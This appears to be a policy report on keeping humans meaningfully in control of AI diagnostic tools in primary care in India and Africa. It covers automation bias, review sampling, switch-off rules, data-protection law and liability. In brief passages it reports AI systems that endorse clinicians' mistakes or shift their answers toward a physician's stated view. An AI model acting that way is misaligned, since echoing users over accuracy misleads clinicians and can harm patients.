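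Doctors don't always copy what an AI tool gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. The notes also did not differ detectably in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that these doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence about community health workers, who have no specialist training.

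ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, argues that an AI tool in primary care is decoration if the worker would still know what to do without its output. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but human checks are weakest for the tools that pass it most easily, because a worker who would not know what to do without the tool is also poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

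### Time, alerts and blame

ICTworks, drawing on an article in *Lancet Primary Care*, describes a rural nurse who sees more than 70 patients a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under seven minutes per patient for the history, the examination, the notes and any thought about the software's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, found earlier research divided on whether time pressure makes people defer more, and concluded that its effect may depend on the task.

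The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Clinicians might try harder, since nobody's health was at stake in the experiment. Still, if a nurse can accept a plan with one tap but has to type a paragraph to reject it, the software's design favours acceptance.

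Frequent warnings cause the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many turn out not to matter. Suppose a tool raises 20 alerts among the nurse's 70 patients, and two of them concern a real danger. If she dismisses all 20 unread, she is right 18 times and comes to see alerts as a waste of time, but the two patients in danger lose the benefit of the tool. Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur together, as in Kenya, where officers disregarded much sound advice but acted on some that was unsafe.

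Blame affects the decision too. ICTworks argues that when something goes wrong, the frontline worker takes the consequences whether or not she used AI. She may still expect more blame for overriding a tool the ministry gave her than for following it. If she expects *k* times as much blame for a mistaken override as for following mistaken advice, she minimizes her expected blame by overriding only when she thinks the chance that the advice is wrong is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% if the blame is equal and 80% if a mistaken override brings four times as much. In the second case, she would follow the tool's advice to keep a child at home even if she thought the child was 70% likely to need a clinic.

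### Skill loss in Polish colonoscopy

A worker who can judge a tool today may lose that ability by relying on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known clinical evidence. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

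The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

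Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before they had the software, although earlier trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 points. Either the software did little for these doctors or something else lowered detection in that period. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, about 6 per 100 examinations.

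Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Three months seems short for an expert to forget how to recognise a growth, so a lapse of attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge.

A village health worker has far less skill to lose than a Polish specialist, but one who starts using the tool in her first week may never learn to work without it. The kind of tool probably matters. The Polish software marked growths while the doctor was still looking for them. Penda's officers had to write a plan before the software gave feedback, and over time their first plans set off fewer red alerts. Programmes could also have workers practise without the tool on some days, as the Polish centres did, so that supervisors could see whether the workers' skills were declining.

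### Eight arrangements and what they cost

| Arrangement | Problem it is meant to solve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The worker drafts a plan before seeing advice | The tool's answer shapes her own | Extra time with each patient |
| The software grades its alerts or advice | Too many alerts, misplaced trust | Less attention to errors with a mild grade |
| Uncertain cases go to a supervisor | The worker cannot judge the advice | Supervisors' time, delay |
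| A test confirms the result before treatment | No independent information | Tests, laboratory staff, travel |
| The programme records overrides | Fear of blame, unreported faults | Paperwork that can discourage overrides |
| Experts review random samples | Errors that workers do not notice | Experts' pay |
| The programme re-tests after a model update | New faults in a familiar tool | Repeated reviews, slower updates |
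| A rule says when to switch the tool off | Nobody acts on known faults | Patients lose the tool's benefits |

### Drafting a plan first

A worker who writes down her own view can compare it with the tool's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis. Some of the 70 US physicians saw the analysis first, while others answered and then saw it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's.

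Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not score higher than those who saw it first. They averaged 82%, compared with 85% for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only ordinary references averaged 75%. The AI-first group scored about 9 points higher than the physicians who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would affect a patient most. They also took 57 seconds less per case, or 92 seconds less when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

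The AI averaged 87% on these cases by itself, so physicians whom it influenced more could be expected to do better. A draft should help mainly when the AI's advice is wrong, and this trial planted no errors. The trial therefore gives a fair idea of how much time drafting takes, but very little idea of how well it protects against bad advice. An extra 57 seconds per patient would add over an hour to the day of the nurse with 70 patients, though most of her cases would be simpler than the trial's.

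The draft can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases where it was given the physician's answer first, and in 1 of the 29 where it answered first. Penda's first version similarly endorsed mistakes in officers' notes. Developers could have the model analyse the patient's symptoms before it receives the worker's plan, though this would require a second request to the model. Even then, a draft only helps workers who can weigh the two answers. In Kano, the health extension workers drafted their plans first and still followed unhelpful suggestions nearly as often as helpful ones.

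### Grading the advice

Penda's colours grade the danger in the clinician's plan, but colours can also show how far to trust the AI's advice. The Pakistani group tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a traffic light and a percentage for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

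This is the most direct evidence that a simple change to the screen can make doctors more discerning. But the trial probably overstates how well the method works, because researchers wrote the errors into the advice, and other LLMs may spot a planted mistake more easily than one they would make themselves. If all the models have little information about a local disease or misread the same Telugu word, they may agree on a wrong answer and show a green light for it. The trial also cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the improvement. The method would need a separate trial with CHWs, because many ASHAs misread simple visual explanations.

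### Supervisors and confirmatory tests

ICTworks recommends plain warnings such as "low confidence, consider referral". A tool can go further and withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of an AI's predictions with clinicians who saw only the confident ones. Withholding the uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians then missed more people with the condition, possibly because some took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. In community care, it would be safer for an uncertain result to start a referral than for the tool to show nothing.

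Someone then has to answer the questions the tool passes on. Suppose a supervisor covers 20 CHWs who each see ten patients a day, and the tool is unsure about one patient in ten. The supervisor would get 20 calls a day, which would take more than three hours at ten minutes each. ASHABot's system for referring questions to nurse-midwives failed under much lighter demand, partly because nobody paid them for the work. Referral also doesn't catch wrong advice that the tool gives with confidence, because the tool never passes those cases on.

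A confirmatory test demands less of the worker because it doesn't rely on her judgment of the software. Of the arrangements in the table, it protects people most reliably against false alarms. But it is costly where few of the flagged people are ill, as in Andhra Pradesh, and people the tool clears don't get the test.

### Recording overrides without punishing them

A record of overrides can protect a worker by showing that she had a reason. It can also show the developer where the tool fails, for example if CHWs in one district keep rejecting its advice on snakebite. ICTworks calls for records that survive staff turnover and for a feedback channel that reaches the developers.

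But a form that appears only when the worker disagrees makes disagreeing more work, and people already avoid disagreeing when it takes effort. In Kano, workers had to explain any error they reported, and they reported very few. A fairer design would require one tap whether the worker follows the advice or rejects it, with a short list of reasons such as "patient looks worse than the notes suggest" or "drug not available". Supervisors would also have to avoid ranking workers by how often they disagree. A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it, and supervisors can tell which only if the advice is assessed separately. No trial seems to have compared ways of recording overrides in community care.

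### Sample review in Tamil Nadu

Google's eye-screening software is an example of how to obtain that separate judgment at scale. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked the software after Aravind Eye Hospitals had used it to screen more than 600,000 people with diabetes in Tamil Nadu. The software grades photographs of the retina and refers anyone whose photograph shows at least moderate damage, shows signs of swelling at the centre of the retina, or cannot be read.

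How much human checking a patient got depended on where she went. At hospitals, ophthalmologists examined everyone. At local vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely. At diabetes clinics, staff took the photographs and the software graded them, and patients did not get a full eye examination. If the software cleared a patient there, an eye specialist was unlikely to look at her.

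About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the software. Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each image. The published sample covers 4,537 patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. It included patients the software had cleared, so the review could find cases the software had missed.

Of the 146 people found to have severe or more advanced disease, the software underrated four as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so it missed none. It missed 3.7% of the wider group with any sight-threatening disease. The software rejected 20.9% of photographs as unreadable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%, and each extra rejection led to a referral that a better reader might have avoided. The problem was worst among patients over 60, about a third of whom had unreadable images.

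These results are strong, and much better evidence than a count of patients found. Their precision depends on how many ill people are in the sample, so it matters little that the sample was under 1% of everyone screened. No cases were missed among the 146, but the true miss rate could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean it failed to refer around 450 others.

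Google and its sister company Verily employed many of the researchers. The team left out images on which the three graders could not agree, probably including some of the hardest cases. The headline figures also combine four and a half years of results, so the average could hide a bad quarter. Brant and colleagues call the process costly but recommend that all makers of such software publish similar results. A programme can use the review to decide whether to trust the software, but the review does not show whether staff would notice a mistake or whether the patients they referred reached a specialist.

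### How many cases to review

A programme with an LLM tool can review its advice in the same way. Suppose it expects about 5% of the replies to be unsafe and wants to know the rate to within 1.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The formula used for the eye study in Dominica gives

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.015² ≈ 811 randomly chosen cases.

If reviewers judge 41 of the 811 replies unsafe, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 6.5%. Halving that range would take four times as many cases. Senior doctors in the Rwandan question study received $9.17 per assessment, and at that rate reviewing 811 cases once would cost about $7,400.

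Several things can push the number up:

- A programme that works in two languages needs about 811 cases in each to know both rates this well.
- Cases from the same worker tend to resemble one another. If reviewers take 20 from each worker and the correlation between them is 0.05, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, or about 1,580 cases.
- The sample has to be random. Cases that workers report as suspicious are worth reading, but they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

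A larger sample does not correct mistakes by the reviewers. Suppose they recognise 80% of the unsafe replies and wrongly mark 5% of the safe ones as unsafe. If 5% of all replies are actually unsafe, they would report 8.75% as unsafe, and more than half of those would be safe. Given how often doctors in Kano disagreed about harm, a programme should have two reviewers read at least some of the same cases before it relies on the total.

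Reviewers should also record what the worker did. Only about 41 of the 811 cases would include unsafe advice. If workers rejected the advice in half of those, the margin of error on that share would be about 15 percentage points either way. The sample would therefore be large enough to judge the software but too small to measure precisely how often workers reject unsafe advice. A programme could learn more by giving workers practice cases with planted errors, as the Pakistani researchers did, provided that no real patient depends on the answer.

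### After an update or a move

Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. A new random sample of 811 cases would reveal a large change but could easily miss a rise in unsafe advice from 5% to 6%, because the margin of error on the difference between two such samples is about 2 percentage points. The programme can check more efficiently by running the new model on a saved set of old cases and having experts read those where its advice differs in substance from the old model's. It should do this before workers see the new version, then sample live cases, since old ones cannot show how workers will phrase questions to the new model.

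A model should be tested again when it moves to a new setting, even if the model itself stays the same. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports how a different eye-screening program performed when minimally trained field workers used it from house to house in 20 regions of India. Its developers had trained it on photographs of dilated pupils, but the field workers used handheld cameras and did not dilate the pupils. The program did far worse than a ministry would have expected from results in eye hospitals. Among 20,489 eyes, it correctly labelled only 63% of those that needed referral, though it may have rejected some of the others as unreadable. Only 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed it.

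### When to switch the tool off

Reviews give a programme control over a tool only if somebody has to act on them. A rule set in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A programme might, for example, agree to suspend its LLM if reviewers find more than 53 unsafe replies among 811. A tool whose true rate of unsafe replies was 5% would exceed that limit by chance in about one review in 50, while one whose rate had risen to 8% would exceed it in more than nine reviews in ten. Because a quarterly review can leave a fault in place for three months, the programme would also need the power to suspend the tool immediately after a single serious event, such as advice to keep a convulsing child at home.

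ICTworks suggests that the organisation running the tool appoint someone to monitor errors, bias and declining performance. That person needs access to any unfavourable figures and the authority to stop the tool without the developer's consent.

Hospitals sometimes abandon AI tools. In Brown University's magazine Medicine@Brown, Jared Anderson of Brown Emergency Medicine in the United States says his department tried software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors never used it to direct care. They saw no compelling reason to think it was better than their usual screening and could not make sense of its decisions, so they discontinued it. Dropping the software was easy because the usual screening was still in place.

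A rural programme may have no such fallback. Before it switches off a tool, it has to consider whether workers would make more mistakes without it, since an LLM that is wrong 8% of the time may still be safer than an unaided worker. For some tools, a fallback is easy to maintain. A district that keeps a working scale at each health post and has ASHAs use it every month can turn off a faulty weighing app the same day.

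## Do the rules require a human final decision, and should they?

WHO and Indian health bodies want people to stay in control of medical decisions, but a health service can ignore their guidance without breaking the law. Data-protection laws in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa contain binding rules, but these restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so a programme might avoid them by having a worker approve every result without examining it. A law that required a human decision at every step would make some patients wait for a person who is unavailable or adds nothing to the decision. The case for requiring a human decision is strongest where software would otherwise turn away someone who has come for help.

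### What WHO asks of governments

WHO published six ethical principles for AI in health in 2021. Under the first, "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies the principles to large multimodal models, which include LLMs and can also process images and other data. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* dates this guidance to 2025, so there may be a later edition. Both WHO documents are non-binding advice to governments.

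WHO asks for something closer to effective human control than formal authority alone, so a clinician who accepts whatever the software advises falls short. It says that health workers should have the information they need to use AI safely, and that patients should understand what part AI plays in their care. It also recommends that governments require developers to assess a tool's effects on ethics, human rights and safety, and that independent auditors check these assessments. One aim is to keep people involved so that patients and health workers do not rely uncritically on wrong answers.

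WHO's principle does not define which steps count as medical decisions. Its tuberculosis recommendation lets software replace the human reader of a chest X-ray, which fits the principle if only diagnosis and treatment count as medical decisions. But when the software clears someone, its reading is usually the final decision.

WHO's 2024 guidance is most demanding about which tools a clinic may use. It says governments should bar the use of unapproved models for clinical decisions outside authorised trials, although regulators may also allow supervised testing in real clinics. A disclaimer on the screen does not exempt a product from medical-device law. WHO admits that regulators in poorer countries already struggle to keep up with medicines. If a regulator cannot assess a tool, the only safeguard may be the health worker using it, who has far less information about it than a regulator would.

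### India's guidelines, device rules and strategy

India's most detailed text is the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023), from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR). The ICMR says humans should have "complete control" of medical decision-making, and it wants human oversight and a manual override to be compulsory for any AI that could cause severe or bodily injury. This requirement clearly covers a tool that recommends drug doses, but it is less clear whether it covers an app that screens coughs for tuberculosis, which injures nobody directly but can leave a person untreated by missing the disease.

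ICMR leaves the final decision to the patient when a doctor and an AI tool disagree. The doctor may consult colleagues or the tool's developers, but has to tell the patient both recommendations. This respects the patient's autonomy, but most patients are less able than the doctor to judge which recommendation is right. It also doesn't help people whose results no doctor reads, because they have no doctor's recommendation to compare with the tool's.

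ICMR's guidelines often use the word "must", but ICMR says only that developers, health professionals and others "may" follow them. An ethics committee can require compliance before it approves a study, but a state government that buys a finished product for routine use may never need a committee's approval.

India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, amended in 2020, are binding and, according to ICMR, cover software that a company intends for a medical purpose. Device rules mainly control which products companies may sell and what evidence they need, but they can also affect who decides. A regulator that approves an X-ray program only as an aid to doctors has in effect required a doctor. In 2023, ICMR wrote that India still needed to develop standards for testing medical software.

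The newest text is the national *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), which the government launched on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of Health and Family Welfare adopted Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare says that humans "must always remain in control". The ministry also calls the strategy a guiding framework, not a mandate, partly because India's states run their own health services. It adopts the principle that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before cautious restraint.

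The ministry's "always" is hard to take literally, because the ministry also recommends sorting AI tools by how much harm they could do and says that the requirements for human oversight may differ between groups. That is sensible, since a program that books appointments doesn't need a clinician's approval. But officials still have to make the important choice of which clinical tools belong in which group.

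In India, the ministry reports that more than 282 million consultations on eSanjeevani, the government's telemedicine service, have used AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses since April 2023. It presents this figure as a sign of better care, but the figure does not measure how often the lists were right or how often clinicians rejected them. If only 1% of the lists were seriously misleading, patients in 2.8 million consultations would have depended on the clinician to notice.

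A new AI law seems unlikely to settle the matter soon. The ministry cites 2025 national guidelines, according to which existing laws are sufficient for most AI risks. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how organisations use personal data, but it gives people no general right to refuse a decision made by software alone.

### Data-protection law in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

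Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa each have a version of that right. Lawmakers wrote it for many kinds of decisions, including those about loans and jobs, and it also applies to health.

| | Kenya: Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Nigeria: Data Protection Act 2023, section 37 | South Africa: Protection of Personal Information Act 2013, section 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions it covers** | Solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects on a person | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated decisions with legal or substantial effects, based on a profile of the person, for example of their health |
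| **Main exceptions** | A contract, a law with safeguards, or the person's consent | A contract, a law with safeguards, or the person's consent | A contract with safeguards, or a law or code of conduct with safeguards |
| **What the person can ask for** | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that software does not make alone | A human to step in, and a chance to comment on and contest the decision | For some contract decisions, a chance to object and enough information about the logic to do so |

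None of these provisions requires a clinician to make every medical decision. Penda's clinical officers in Kenya may ignore the software's warnings, so their decisions are not solely automated. A screening programme comes much closer to solely automated decisions if its software clears X-rays that no person looks at. The programme could argue that not giving a laboratory test to someone who feels well has no significant effect on them. That argument would be much weaker for someone who came to the clinic with a cough.

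The exception for consent could remove much of the protection in Kenya and Nigeria. A clinic can add a sentence about automated decisions to its registration form, and a patient with no other clinic within reach will probably sign it. Regulators could question whether such consent is freely given, but the patient would first have to know that software made the decision and then complain.

### How a nominal human step weakens the rule

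Whether a person's approval satisfies the rules depends largely on how courts and regulators read the word "solely". Suppose a Kenyan clinic uses software to choose which patients with a cough get a tuberculosis test, and no exception applies. Letting the software decide alone would break the rule, so the clinic has a nurse approve the results. She sees only the scores and approves one every 15 seconds.

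If her click counts as a human decision, the rule no longer applies. The patients get the same results but lose the right to written notice and to a fresh decision. A nominal human step can therefore leave patients less protected than they would be in a programme that openly relied on software under one of the exceptions, because that programme would still have to notify them.

The European Union's data-protection law contains a similar right, so European authorities have faced the same problem. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data-protection regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule with a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The nurse's approval would not meet that standard.

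The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when accepting or refusing a customer. By analogy, a company that supplies tuberculosis scores could be making the decision when clinics nearly always follow them. European rulings do not bind African courts, but the Kenyan and Nigerian provisions are close enough to the European one that lawyers there could make the same argument.

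To apply this standard to a clinic, a regulator would have to ask how long the reviewer has for each case, what she can see besides the score, and whether she can order a test the software did not recommend. A record of when she overrode the software would help only if someone also checked the results independently.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a CHW's phone advises care at home for a feverish child, the CHW agrees, and the child dies. More than one party may be at fault. The developer may have trained the model badly. The company that adapted it may have left out a danger sign. The ministry may have loaded an old guideline. The organisation that employs the CHW may have given her no training, and she may have missed something she should have seen.

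ICMR says the designer, developer or manufacturer may be responsible for flaws in how the tool works, and the user or the organisation may be responsible for using it badly. An injured patient has a right to compensation, and "all stakeholders" have a duty to pay it. Because the duty is shared, a family may not know whom to ask, and each party can blame the others. ICMR therefore wants the parties to agree on their responsibilities before they start using a tool.

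India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare similarly recommends allocating liability case by case to the developer, the organisation that deploys the tool, the service provider or the user, starting with whether each of them followed the standards for safety, security and transparency. This gives companies a reason to meet the standards, but it requires good records. The family would need to find out what the CHW entered, what advice appeared on the phone and which version of the model was running that day. Where a clinic keeps its notes on paper and a phone works offline, that evidence may not exist.

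WHO says the burden should not fall only on the people who use a tool, because they had no part in building the model and may not understand its limits. It reports that large technology companies lobbied officials, including in the European Union, to regulate particular applications and leave the underlying models alone. The companies argued that regulating the models themselves would put the whole burden on developers. WHO accepts that a developer cannot answer for every use of a general model, but says that freeing developers from all responsibility would leave a serious gap.

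The roles can overlap. In WHO's terms, OpenAI is the developer of the model behind Penda's tool, and Penda is both provider and deployer. The more a provider's product departs from the original model in ways the developer cannot control, the more of the regulatory burden WHO would place on the provider.

Liability is especially hard to settle for CHWs because they have no professional licence. A medical council can suspend a doctor, and a court can compare her conduct with what other competent doctors would have done. Kenya's clinical officers and Nigeria's health extension workers also register with professional boards. An ASHA has no comparable body to hear a complaint against her, and no settled professional standard for when to reject the advice on her phone. She also has no professional body to defend her if she rejects it for a good reason and turns out to be wrong.

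An employer is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, but the Indian government classes ASHAs as volunteers, so a state could dispute that it employs them. Suing the ASHA herself would bring a family little money. ICMR's guidelines refer mostly to "health professionals", so it is unclear how much of the responsibility they describe is hers.

Training may not fill this gap. The ministry recommends a basic understanding of AI for all health workers, and stronger training in ethics, law and accountability for those with more responsibility. ASHAs would then learn the least about who is accountable for a mistake, although as users they could be among those held accountable.

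Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, a comment in *The Lancet Primary Care*, that introducing AI without training, supervision and clear responsibilities can shift liability onto workers already under strain. It can also distress them when a tool is wrong but they cannot avoid using it.

A government could reduce the problem by paying families from a fund without requiring them to prove who was at fault, as many countries do for vaccine injuries. It could then recover the money from any company whose product was defective. The CHW would still have to explain what she did, but the family's compensation would not depend on blaming her. However, companies may take less care if the government rarely pursues them for the money.

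### Reasons to require a person

One argument for a human final decision is that the worker has information the software lacks. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health programmes in Africa, says in its 2026 principles that CHWs should keep authority over decisions, and that programmes should encourage them to question and override AI advice that goes against their judgment. It stresses their expertise and the trust they have built in their communities. A CHW may know, for example, that a child's brother died of malaria last year or that the mother will not travel at night.

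However, knowing a family well does not make someone good at recognising disease. Last Mile Health itself cites studies in which Ethiopian CHWs managed only about a third of cases correctly. A CHW could also enter what she knows into the phone without making the final decision. But the software can use only what somebody thought to enter, and that may leave out the most important fact because nobody expected it to matter.

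Authority is also of little use to workers who don't know when to use it. Last Mile Health reports a survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition of more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries. Of these, 80% already used AI tools in their daily work, half had received no training or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override a recommendation. CHWs who answer such a survey probably use more technology than most. The other five in six may be overconfident. In Kano, health extension workers nearly always thought the LLM had helped them, but the doctors who saw the same patients found little improvement.

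Consent is another reason to involve a person. ICMR says that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care, understand its risks and be free to refuse it. Somebody has to explain the choice, answer questions and offer an alternative, and a CHW who speaks the patient's language can explain it better than a form can. But consent doesn't require that person to make the medical decision, because patients can agree to let software decide, just as they agree to laboratory tests that a machine reads.

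Indian policymakers rely heavily on accountability to justify giving a human the final decision. ICMR points out that nobody can hold software responsible for its judgments, and the health ministry says that accountability for what AI does must lie with people. Both are right that somebody has to be accountable. That could be the official who approved the tool or the ministry that runs the programme, just as a ministry answers for a faulty batch of test strips. Making the CHW the final decision-maker gives the family someone to hold responsible, but she is the wrong person if she had no way to spot the error.

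People may also catch mistakes before they reach a patient. ICMR warns that full automation risks misinterpretation and wants AI in health care to be appropriately supervised at all times. Last Mile Health commits, for now, to clinical review that catches errors in AI output before they reach patients. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria only partly support this argument, because workers there often followed bad advice as well as good. People are probably most useful for catching errors that are obvious on the spot, such as an answer about the wrong illness. Expert review of random samples is likely to work better for subtler faults that affect many patients.

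### Reasons to let software decide some steps

The strongest argument against requiring a human final decision is that many patients have no qualified person to make it. Brey and colleagues cite a projected worldwide shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030. They describe arrangements in which AI supports a specialist, a general doctor, a telemedicine service, a CHW or other frontline clinician, or patients looking after themselves. The cost per visit falls from the first arrangement to the last, and they expect the cheaper ones to handle more care over time. When patients look after themselves with an AI tool, no health worker takes part in the decision.

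Brey and colleagues want tools to combine an LLM with fixed rules taken from guidelines. They also want developers to specify and test when a tool passes a patient to a person, including in local languages. They do not propose to replace clinicians, and they would slow the spread of any tool whose decisions people cannot understand, review and correct. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which funds such tools, so they are not neutral about the technology's promise.

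Their figures also suggest that software alone would not solve the problem. They cite an estimate that 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 low- and middle-income countries are associated with inadequate access to good care, mostly among people who did reach a health service. Some of those people saw a clinician who made a poor decision that better advice might have prevented, but others needed a drug, a blood test or an operation that was not available. WHO warns that enthusiasts tend to overestimate what these models can do and play down the difficulties of using them safely.

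A second objection to mandatory human decisions is that review can add delay without adding accuracy. Last Mile Health expects oversight to become more selective as evidence grows, so that it works as a safety layer and not "as a bottleneck". For example, a hypothetical hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, but its only radiologist can read 100. If software flags 20 of the 200, the radiologist can read every flagged X-ray but not the full 200.

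| After 20 working days | She has to read every X-ray, in order of arrival | She reads flagged X-rays first, then as many others as she can |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays she has read | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged X-rays she has read | About 200 | 400 |
| Flagged X-rays still waiting | About 200 | 0 |
| Cleared X-rays she has not read | About 1,800, still waiting for her | 2,000, which the software alone has read |

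If the software misses disease in one of every 500 X-rays it clears, selective review leaves about four cases undetected among the 2,000 X-rays she has not read. If she must read every X-ray, about the same number of missed cases are in the queue. She may find them eventually, but the queue grows by 100 X-rays a day, and about 200 flagged patients are also waiting.

The hospital could also keep the rule and use the software to move flagged X-rays to the front of the queue. That would help the flagged patients, but everyone else might wait indefinitely for a result. Hiring a second radiologist would be better, and one objection to selective review is that it gives a government a reason not to hire one. The comparison also depends on the figure of one missed case in 500, which the hospital would have to check on its own patients.

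Software also gives an image the same score at the end of a long shift as at the beginning, whereas WHO's tuberculosis panel found that trained people often disagree about an X-ray. But software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a human reader and a program each miss 10 of every 100 people with a disease. If a second, equally accurate person reads the same images and her errors are independent of the first reader's, the two together miss only one person in 100. Running the program a second time would miss the same 10 people. In practice, a second human reader helps less than this because some images are difficult for everyone.

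Consistent errors can also affect mainly one group of patients. ICMR asks for a tool to stop operating at any sign of bias until the manufacturer shows that it has fixed the fault. Suspending and fixing software is easier than correcting the separate prejudices of a thousand health workers, but only if somebody compares results between groups. A programme that doesn't record patients' language or caste cannot check whether its tool makes more errors for some of these groups.

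### Which decisions need a person

A law could treat decisions differently depending on what happens when they are wrong. A clinician or laboratory will usually correct the mistake if software sends a person for an unnecessary test, but there may be nobody to correct it if the software keeps a sick person at home. A government could therefore let software refer patients or order low-risk tests without approval, but require a capable person to be available before it turns away anyone who came for care. That person should be able to refer the patient whatever the software advises.

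Under this rule, software may order more tests than a laboratory can handle. Someone in the programme still has to set a limit, and should answer for the patients it leaves out. For treatments that could seriously injure a patient, ICMR's compulsory override is a sensible minimum, though it does not protect patients if the worker cannot recognise a dangerous dose.

The case for requiring a person to make the final decision is weaker in house-to-house screening, where people have not sought care. It would be reasonable to let software clear them if the programme has measured how many cases the software misses in that population, tells people that a negative result does not rule out disease, and makes it easy for them to come back if they have symptoms.

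The question is hardest when a CHW is the only person available and the tool exists because her own decisions are often wrong. Ethiopia will soon have to choose whether to require a human final decision in this situation. Its health ministry and Last Mile Health run HEP Assist, a call centre that CHWs phone about difficult cases. The staff who answer use an AI tool based on the ministry's protocols and talk the CHW through the decision. By March 2026, more than 650 CHWs had used the service, in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that the CHW got the guidance she asked for in 90% of these, but this figure doesn't show how often the guidance was right.

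The partners now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 CHWs. CHWs will get answers faster, and the service will be able to reach far more of them, but call-centre staff will no longer consider the AI's advice before the CHW hears it. Last Mile Health wants the CHW to keep her authority, so both arrangements would satisfy a rule requiring a human final decision, even though the human check would be much weaker after the change.

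If CHWs manage a third of cases correctly on their own, a tool that is right in 60% of cases would help their patients overall, even if the CHWs followed it blindly. But 40 in every 100 patients would then get the wrong care, and probably nobody would notice. Before withdrawing the call-centre staff, the ministry could give the tool directly to some CHWs, keep the staff for others, and have clinicians examine a random sample of patients from both groups. That would show how many errors the staff catch and whether catching them is worth the cost and the wait.
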